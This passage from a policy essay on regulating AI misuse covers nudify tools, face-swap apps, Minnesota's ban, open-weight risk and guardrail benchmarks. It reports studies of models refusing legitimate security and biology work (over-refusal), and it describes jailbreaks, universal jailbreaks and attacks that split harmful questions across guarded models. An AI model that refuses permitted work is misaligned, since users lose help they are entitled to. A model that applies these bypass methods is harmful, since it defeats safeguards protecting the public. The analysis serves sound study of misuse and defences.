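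The order of events does not establish xAI's motive. A subscription links each request to a payment record, so a company might introduce one to discourage anonymous abuse. Whatever the reason, the company then earns revenue from the misuse that remains, and it could lose some of that revenue each time it improves its filters. A rule could remove this conflict by requiring a company to disable a feature while it repairs the guardrails, instead of selling access to it.

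In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei called the delays costly. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models. Those people are a large part of *c* for a company racing its rivals.

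The two cases show that companies selling similar technology can make very different choices about the same trade-off, so the market does not force all of them to be permissive. The comparison is not a controlled one, because Anthropic was worried about misuse such as hacking and acted before release, while xAI had trouble with sexual images and acted after release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains this by arguing that responsible practices can spread through competition. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Investors did not appear to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened that day. However, one morning's price is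 weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than a month.

Amodei does not think these forces are enough. The essay also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", and most of it proposes legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and independent testing. A law that bound Anthropic's rivals would make its own caution less expensive, but the argument holds regardless of that interest. During a voluntary pause by Anthropic, a customer who wants a more capable model can buy one from another company, so the pause reduces misuse only as far as competitors match it or have stronger filters.

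A voluntary policy can also change when it becomes too expensive. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that companies should remain legally liable for harm caused by their carelessness, but that liability alone is not enough. In the comparison, lawsuits raise *f*, but *p* stays close to zero when victims cannot trace an image to a company or cannot afford to sue.

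### Four targets for rules

"Regulating the business model" can mean at least four things, and they bind different companies.

| Target | What a rule might require | Whom it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product sold | No one may offer a tool for undressing real people | Specialist providers | Operators who hide or work abroad |
| The revenue | Payment firms must find such sellers and stop serving them | Card processors, cryptocurrency exchanges, sellers of in-app currencies | Free tools and volunteers |
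| The channel of distribution | Services must stop hosting, listing or advertising such tools | Hosts, search engines, app stores, advertising and social networks | Customers who already know where to go |
| The decision to release | Companies must test a feature for misuse and fix serious failures before launch | Consumer services and developers | Models that are already public |

Banning nudify tools is the clearest way to say what is wrong, but the ban has to distinguish them from image editors that people can misuse in the same way. A nudify site can avoid a rule based on advertising by calling itself a clothes changer. Basing the rule on what a tool does when tested would also cover careless companies, which may be what its supporters want.

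Rules on revenue suit any abuse sold to the public. They could hamper nudify sites and the sellers of criminal chatbots, who charge by the month. They would do nothing about determined actors with their own funding, such as the Russian influence network CopyCop, which has no customers and whose servers Russian military intelligence reportedly paid for.

Both revenue and distribution rules also give private companies considerable power over who may do business. Governments can obtain that power informally. Bridy's *Internet Payment Blockades* (2015) recounts how American copyright and trademark owners failed to get a law or court ruling that would make card companies act against sellers of pirated and counterfeit goods. The executive branch then secured a voluntary agreement under which the companies would cut off merchants after a complaint. Such agreements are quick to arrange, but a merchant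 that loses its payment service by mistake may have no court to appeal to. In a hurried blockade against nudify sites, lawful sellers of adult material would be the most likely to be wrongly cut off. A statute could at least require evidence, notice and a right of appeal.

Release rules fill a gap that the other three leave. A developer that publishes an open-weight model normally earns nothing from the nudify sites that use it, so cutting off the sites' income does not change the developer's reasons for publishing. The developer gains popularity instead, and for an image or video model, some of it comes from people who want sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release such models without effective data filtering or other safeguards contribute to foreseeable harm. A release rule would give developers a reason to add these safeguards before they publish.

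## The view that law should punish misuse and leave tools alone

Release rules would bind every developer of a capable model, including those whose users do nothing wrong. Defenders of open development think this puts the duty on the wrong party, because the wrongdoer is the person who makes a fake nude of a classmate or sends a fraudulent email. Restricting an image or text model also affects the many people who use it lawfully. These defenders want legislatures to punish people who make and spread abusive material, let victims sue, and restrict a tool only if it adds harm that would not otherwise occur.

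The formula *b* × (1 − *d*) takes the number of attempts at misuse as given, but supporters of this view are counting on punishment to lower that number by making people afraid to try.

### What open-weight models provide

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what restricting open-weight models would put at risk. Some of its 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

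Privacy is the simplest benefit of open models, since a hospital can keep its records on its own computers. Open models also help researchers. One team simulating how people behave online needed a model that would produce toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Companies also regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on them.

Open weights also help small firms compete. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, worth about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and a small firm that downloads the weights avoids that expense. It can also set its own rules for which topics the model covers, whereas the developer of a closed model sets them for every customer.

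Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these claims. Some research needs training data that developers of open-weight models often don't release, and releasing weights does little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

The privacy benefit is also hard to separate from the risk. A developer cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded copy, so it can neither read the hospital's records nor detect people making NCII. No rule can let the developer monitor those people without also reducing the hospital's privacy.

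### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They propose six steps for assessing this risk and work through two examples.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
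| Existing risk | Attackers already had automatic tools | Photo editors and face-swap programs; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Social networks can remove images, but the software had already spread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can use models adapted to a chosen person; documented victims |
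| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on ordinary devices |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the added risk low for software flaws and "considerable" for NCII. The NCII finding matters here because photo editing is the usual example of a tool that legislatures left alone. A skilled person could make a convincing fake nude in Photoshop decades ago, but few people had the skill, and each picture took work. Nudify tools removed both limits, and a comparison based only on whether the harm was possible before will miss the increase in how many people can cause it.

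The choice of baseline can also predetermine the answer. Once 181 nudify sites exist, a 182nd adds almost nothing, and the same is true of the next image model that people can adapt for abuse. Someone who compares each product with everything already available could conclude that no single one adds much harm, although together they account for all of it. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so the problem is in how people apply the argument. For nudify tools, the fairer comparison is with a world without them.

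The argument is stronger for written instructions. An open-weight model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can public websites. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack, in which case controls on later steps would do more good.

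Both studies tested models that are now nearly three years old. A search engine also leaves users to find, judge and combine the right pages, while a good model does this for them and answers follow-up questions. The defence that material is already online therefore holds only where finding and understanding it was never the obstacle. The low rating for software flaws is also out of date, now that an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on known browser flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and wanted researchers to repeat the assessment as models improved.

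They also reviewed seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six did not establish that open-weight models add risk, though the risk may still exist. With so little evidence, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Defenders of open development put it on whoever wants a restriction, because the restriction's drawbacks are certain, while their opponents put it on the developer, because nobody can recall published weights. The six steps cannot settle this disagreement, since they include no way of weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

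### Face-swap apps as a hard case

A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body, and most customers want a joke or a film poster of themselves. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) investigated how many of these ordinary apps would also produce a fake nude.

The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. Of these, 155 worked and let the user supply both pictures. The researchers tried four pairs of AI-generated images on each app. Each pair had a clothed person's face and a nude body, and the pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin. The researchers acted as ordinary customers, paying where an app required it, and did not try to get around any filters.

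All four swaps succeeded on 109 apps, or 70 per cent. Another 16 apps blocked only some pairs, and 30 blocked every pair. Half of the 16 failed only on people with darker skin, so their filters protected only some potential victims. Eighty per cent of iPhone apps and 59 per cent of Android apps allowed every swap. The researchers suggest this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple has no equivalent rule.

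None of the apps advertised nudification. The terms of service for 38 of them required consent from the people pictured, but those apps were no more likely than the others to have a working filter. An app store therefore cannot identify unsafe apps from their advertising or terms and has to test them.

Daffalla and colleagues counted the apps that lacked a filter but did not study customers, so their results don't measure how many people abuse the apps. They also used a single search term and left out apps that only edit video, so the number of unsafe apps is probably higher than 109.

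A ban on tools sold for undressing people would cover none of the study's 155 apps. A ban on any tool capable of producing such images would cover all of them, including the 30 with working filters, and would also cover ordinary photo editors. A rule against offering the feature without a safeguard would cover 109 apps, or 125 if a filter that sometimes fails counts as no safeguard. Only this last rule separates careful developers from careless ones, but it imposes a duty on toolmakers, which defenders of this view want to avoid.

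They can reply that the marginal risk is small, because the user has to find a nude picture first and a patient person could combine the two photographs by hand. But most people would not take the trouble, which is also the weakness of the comparison with Photoshop. The word "tool" also fits these apps poorly. According to their privacy policies, 81 of them process faces on remote servers and 17 do it on the customer's phone. A company that runs every edit on computers it controls can check each one, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

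### Vague duties and hasty removal

Minnesota has written a broad version of such a duty into law. From 1 August 2026, anyone who controls a website, app or program "must not allow a user to access, download or use" it to nudify a picture, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) describes this as strict liability, meaning a company can be liable even if it was not careless and did not know of the misuse. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation.

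xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. It objects that the ban applies even when the person pictured agreed to the image or made it, and that "intimate part" includes areas of the body people routinely show in public, according to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*. The company accepts that the state may prohibit people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. That is close to the view that law should punish the misuse alone, although The Next Web (2026) calls xAI "an awkward plaintiff" because it faces lawsuits and investigations over the same harm. The US Justice Department has backed xAI's challenge, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

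In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch. On 2 October, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

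Civil-liberties groups have made related objections to rules on removing images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a complaint. While Congress was debating the bill, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and 11 other organisations wrote to the Senate with their concerns. EFF warned that the removal rule covers "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content", a wider category than the act's own definition of NCII, and that people could use it in bad faith to take down lawful speech. Ortutay reported for the Associated Press that EFF considered 48 hours "rarely enough time to verify whether the speech is actually illegal" and expected platforms to rely on automated filters, which it called "infamously blunt tools".

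FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects that legal terms such as "arousing", "humiliating" and "degrading" are "highly subjective". It fears that platforms will protect themselves by removing family beach photos, sports team pictures or images of people's scars.

These criticisms concern pictures that people have already posted, so they do not apply directly to a ban on tools, but the incentive is similar. A company that risks a penalty for letting harmful images through, but not for blocking harmless ones, will block too much. With an image generator, that could mean refusing requests for swimwear, medical illustrations and art.

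Strict liability makes the problem worse for small developers. Suppose an app's filter stops 99 per cent of 1,000 attempts to make a fake nude. The ten that get through could expose the app's owner to fines of up to $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. The unsafe apps that charged for face swaps cost $5.47 on average, so one maximum fine would equal the income from about 90,000 purchases. xAI can afford to fight such a law in court, but a two-person company would more likely drop the feature or leave the state.

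Installing some filter seems less burdensome than preventing every failure. Daffalla and colleagues found no significant link between an app's popularity and its safety, though one might expect such a link if only large companies could afford a filter. A duty to take reasonable precautions would therefore be much easier for small firms to meet than a duty never to fail. Minnesota's law spares some of these firms by exempting tools that require real technical skill to use. The exemption probably covers many open-weight models in their raw form but not the simple apps that people build on them.

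### Who can be punished, and when

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, explains why the state did not think punishing users was enough. One reason is that, according to testimony to the state legislature, more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Others will find that the offender lives in another country.

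Both problems also affect rules on providers. Most nudify sites hide their owners, and only 3 of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested came from American developers. But one provider may serve a million customers, so finding a provider is worth far more effort than finding a single customer. In the meantime, regulators can put pressure on the provider's hosts and payment companies.

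An offender's anonymity also depends on which tool they used. xAI can sue people who misuse Grok partly because it has account records. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such records with anyone. Punishing users is therefore more practical on the consumer services that already have guardrails than with the models that defenders of this view most want to leave unrestricted.

Schoolchildren pose a different problem, because their victims can often identify them. Daffalla and colleagues cite WIRED and Indicator, which counted incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. A 14-year-old boy who makes a picture between lessons is unlikely to have weighed the penalty, and few people want courts to treat him as they would an adult. Making the tool harder to get would protect his classmates and keep him from committing an offence.

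Prosecution also comes after the harm, even when it succeeds. Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they had known and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of the three missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify and warn the other women. Defenders of this view can answer that the fear of punishment prevents some offences, but that requires would-be offenders to expect to be caught.

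Minnesota's lawyers also dispute that a ban on tools restricts speech. Borrowing from an earlier court ruling, they compare nudification software to lock picks and argue that selling picks for breaking into bookshops is not expression merely because the burglar wants to read. The comparison fits a nudify site better than it fits Grok, which people mostly use for other things.

Defenders of nudify sites could point to adults who want nude pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. A provider that cared about those customers would check for consent, but in one study given to legislators, fewer than half of nudify apps even asked about it. Kapoor and colleagues support open-weight models, but they think a crackdown on distributing models tailored to make non-consensual intimate imagery is "feasible and warranted".

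## How well filters and refusals perform in tests

All five views depend partly on *b*, the share of harmful requests that guardrails stop. Researchers usually estimate it by sending a model or filter requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, then counting the mistakes. The results vary greatly with the product, the topic and who wrote the requests.

### Two kinds of mistake

A guardrail can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Popular services handle so many requests that even a very low rate of either mistake produces many errors. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmful requests and a billion harmless ones. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the harmful requests lets 100,000 through. If it blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it turns away a million.

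About one in eleven of this filter's 10.9 million blocks is a mistake. That share depends on how common misuse is. If only 100,000 of the requests had been harmful, the same filter would have stopped 99,000 of them and still blocked a million harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocks would then have been mistakes. A filter for a very rare kind of misuse, such as seeking help with biological weapons, therefore needs an extremely low false positive rate.

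Filters typically score each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

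A better filter can miss fewer harmful requests and also block fewer harmless ones, whereas moving the cut-off reduces one mistake by increasing the other. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, compared the filters that three large cloud platforms offer their customers. The researchers put the same model behind each filter and chose the strictest settings.

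| Platform | Harmful requests blocked, out of 123 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

The second platform blocked 47 more harmful requests than the first and only five more harmless ones. The third blocked just two more harmful requests than the second but 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless requests it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. The tests ended before March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed. Palo Alto Networks also sells products for protecting AI systems, which gives it an interest in finding gaps.

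These figures cover only the filters that check requests. The filters that check answers caught almost nothing, partly because the model had often already refused, which left them nothing to block. A weak score for one layer therefore does not mean the whole product is weak.

### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

A filter may do well in a test because its developer trained it on similar requests, or on the test itself. Young (2025) checked for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by testing ten downloadable filter models on 1,300 requests from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new requests expressed a harmful aim in ordinary professional language.

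| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests allowed | Correct on public requests | Correct on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard, the best filter on public requests, had the largest drop in accuracy. Granite-Guardian had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time to begin with.

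Part of the drop comes from the mix of requests. About 500 of the 1,300 public requests were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. LlamaGuard allows nearly everything, so it gets harmless requests right without detecting anything. Assuming it allowed all ten of the new harmless requests, it caught about 22 per cent of the harmful public requests and 19 per cent of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point drop almost disappears when only harmful requests are counted. Qwen3Guard's drop barely shrinks on the same measure, as it caught about 91 per cent of the harmful public requests and 29 per cent of the harmful new ones.

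Young suspects that some developers trained their filters on the public collections, but could not prove it. The new requests may instead have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles likely to succeed. Some were also ambiguous. One was a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into revealing information), which a filter might reasonably allow. With only 145 new requests, each score is uncertain by about eight percentage points, but that is far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

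In more than a tenth of their responses, two of the filters answered the request they were supposed to classify, sometimes producing harmful material.

Young left out the commercial filters of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because their terms prohibit such tests. The results therefore apply mainly to filters that a small company might download and add to its own product. A company that chose Qwen3Guard for its published score could get much less protection than it expected.

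### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Other tests examine models' answers. In July 2026 a London-based non-profit published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, summarised in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The non-profit sent 27 models almost 2,500 requests based on ways that terrorists use AI.

The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. A researcher who searched the answers only for phrases like "I can't help with that" could count both as refusals and report a rate of 72 per cent.

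43 per cent of the responses were not full refusals, but some of these were of little use to an attacker. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because one detailed answer can matter more than many vague ones.

When the testers changed a request's stated purpose from harmful to innocent but kept its technical content the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Some increase is reasonable, since a person who announces a plan to hurt people should get less help than one who does not. But a model usually cannot check a user's stated purpose, and a determined actor will hide a harmful one.

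Protection also varied by topic. Models refused roughly 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Many people have innocent questions about knives, which may explain some of the difference, but not the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons. Developers have apparently concentrated on the most recognisable threats.

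Most of the 27 models were open-weight. Two had been modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding those two would raise the rate of full refusals to about 61 per cent. Each model would also have received only about 90 requests across 26 kinds of misuse, which is too few to rank the models on any one kind.

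The testers used only English, asked no follow-up questions, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative minimum, and a persistent user would probably get more help than the testers did. But the benchmark does not measure how many people make such requests, or whether a provider would notice repeated requests from one account.

The averages are also a poor guide to popular services because the sample included so few closed models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested consumer chatbots with scenarios about planning violence. Meta AI assisted in 97 per cent of responses and Perplexity in all of them, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

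### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

A block rate depends on which requests the testers choose. Some researchers instead measure how long a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its guardrails should block. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a category, so it is much more serious than a single request getting through.

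The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder in some areas. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse, using a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

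AISI found much less progress outside biology and for open-weight models. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the estimated cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

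A system that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop almost any casual user. But the first system took only ten minutes to break, because someone had already published a method. Once a working method is public, protection depends on how quickly the company fixes the flaw.

Anthropic has published some of the best results for a filter, though only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage uses very little compute and monitors the protected model's internal activity during every conversation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a second filter, which uses more compute and evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it does not block anything by itself.

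The system refused 0.05 per cent of requests when the company ran it on real traffic in December 2025, compared with 0.38 per cent for a version described in 2025. At the lower rate, a billion requests would still lead to 500,000 refusals. Some of those requests would presumably be harmful, so fewer than 500,000 of the refusals would be wrongful.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw. None found a way to make the system answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

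Tests of the older design found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have expected to find about four in the new system. Even if the new system were no better, they would have had roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The drop in refusals also looks smaller when the new system is compared with a later version of the older design, which refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The clearest gain was in efficiency. The new system's filter needed less than 4 per cent of the computing power that the later version's filtering used, so companies have less reason to leave it out.

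### What wrongful refusals cost

Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nuclear weapon, so a filter can block such requests without affecting many legitimate users. Requests about computer security are harder to filter because defenders study the same techniques that attackers use.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, including 43.8 per cent of those about making a system more secure and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading activity logs. The researchers counted evasive or vague answers as refusals.

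The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained suspicious words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent of the others. But the overall refusal rate implies that only about one request in twenty contained such words, so almost nine in ten of the refused requests did not. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which an innocent user cannot easily avoid by choosing different words.

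The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from users who said they were authorised to do the work, but only 13.7 per cent when the researchers removed that claim. In the terrorism benchmark, by contrast, claiming an innocent purpose made models more helpful. The results do not conflict, because the models and topics were different, but in both cases an unverified claim changed how the models responded.

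All three models dated from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6 to 19.5 per cent, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. The problem remains, however. Criminals can use a model stripped of its refusals, while a company's security staff may have to use an approved product. An automated security system may also be unable to rephrase a refused request, and could leave a task unfinished during an attack.

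Anthropic faces the same trade-off with Fable 5, a much more capable model. Without safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic says its filters should allow malware analysis and defensive configuration, which the 2024 models often refused. The filters deliberately block penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic will therefore record refusals of this work as correct, even though the testers who asked for help will see them as wrongful.

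Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that let the model look for software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

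In biology, by contrast, Anthropic made its filter less restrictive. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. The company rewrote the rules for what counts as harmful and retrained the filter, rather than only moving the cut-off. It says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for those it misses.

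A block on Fable 5 is also less disruptive than an outright refusal, because the system passes the request to a less capable model. A patient asking about a blood test may hardly notice, but a drug researcher loses the abilities that made the stronger model useful. Those abilities are why Anthropic still blocks much professional biology, though it now offers verified life scientists some models with looser biology safeguards. Verifying users can reduce wrongful refusals without loosening the filter for everyone, but it takes time and excludes people without recognised credentials.

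### From a test score to harm

Most block rates count single requests, but a person can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of being stopped, someone who made *n* attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − *b*ⁿ

If a guardrail blocked 90 per cent of attempts, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If it blocked 99 per cent, the chance would be about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail every time and a wording that works once may keep working. Still, the calculation shows why the same guardrail can stop most casual users but few determined actors, and why it helps to suspend accounts early, which limits the number of attempts.

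Getting past a guardrail is only the first step towards harm, but a count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that reveals software flaws other models can also find and one that produces a working attack on a power grid. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. Its proposed severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, however easily it works. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion about its own product, but the scale follows the same principle as marginal risk.

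Test requests also don't represent what people ask in real life. Researchers choose them to cover many dangers or to be difficult, while a real service may receive the same crude request thousands of times. A filter that fails on half of a difficult test might stop nearly all everyday misuse, or almost none if users have learned one wording that works. These scores also can't be used as estimates of *b* for nudify-style misuse, because the tests used text and did not ask for sexual images of real people.

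Test scores are most useful for comparing products. If two products are given the same requests and one blocks far more harmful ones without blocking more harmless ones, it is better protected against that kind of request. Estimating the harm prevented requires evidence from actual use, such as the counts of Grok's public images before and after its restrictions.

For terrorism, that evidence is very thin. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded over 30 publicly known cases of people getting practical help from AI with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that some people get past guardrails or use tools that have none. But nobody can tell from them how many others gave up after a refusal, because people who abandon a plan rarely appear in public records.

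## Misuse spread across several tools

A guardrail can act only on what is sent to its own service, and a harmful project may be split up so that no service receives all of it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used chatbots at each stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Many honest applicants also ask chatbots to draft cover letters or suggest answers to interview questions. These applications were fraudulent because the identities were false, which a chatbot has no way to check.

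The steps can also run on different services. One model might write a script and another turn it into a video, which the operators post on an ordinary website. In 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that people can combine models, each of which seems safe by itself, to complete harmful tasks that none of the models would complete alone. Each company sees only a fragment, and the operators may combine the pieces on a private computer that none of the companies can see.

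Block rates miss this kind of misuse, because someone who divides up a project may never send a request that testers would label harmful.

### How much divided requests help

Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much a well-guarded model helps someone who never asks it an openly harmful question. Existing tests were poorly suited to this because weak models without guardrails could already do many of the tasks, and strong models answered many of the harder questions without refusing. The team therefore generated thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They kept a question only if weak models got it wrong, well-guarded models refused it, and several strong, more permissive models agreed on the answer. This left 50 questions, about 1 per cent of the total. The team made another 15 about cybersecurity in the same way.

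The simulated attacker had a weak, unguarded model and could also query a strong, guarded one. The table shows the share of biology questions the attacker got right with four of the seven guarded models.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided into harmless-looking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
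| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5 scored far below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing because refusals counted as wrong answers. The weak model did no better than guessing when it worked alone. Compared with the weak model's score, dividing the questions gained the attacker about 25 percentage points with GPT-5, half the gain the table appears to show. With only 50 questions, the score is uncertain by about 14 points, which is less than the gain. However, choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out an attack.

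The guardrails blocked many of the divided questions. GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42 per cent, but the attacker could still use a partial set of answers. When a model was willing to answer a question directly, splitting it up made the final answer less accurate. The method is therefore useful mainly against models with strong refusals, and it may become more attractive to determined actors as refusals improve.

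Gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being much more willing to answer these questions directly, so dividing the questions avoided fewer refusals. The smaller gains therefore don't show that the models were better protected. The explanation is incomplete, because a model's willingness to answer directly should not reduce the attacker's advantage over a weak model working alone. Fifteen questions are too few to settle the matter.

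All these gains depend on guarded models being better than the ones people can download and modify so that they don't refuse requests. Someone who could run an equally good model at home would have less reason to divide the work, although a company's service might still be faster or have better tools.

### Operations that combined several tools

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several models. One example was a Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls Stop News. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and, in the most elaborate cases, instructions for a video generator. They apparently made the videos with another company's model, then posted them on YouTube and TikTok. OpenAI could read the instructions but could not establish which model had generated the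 videos.

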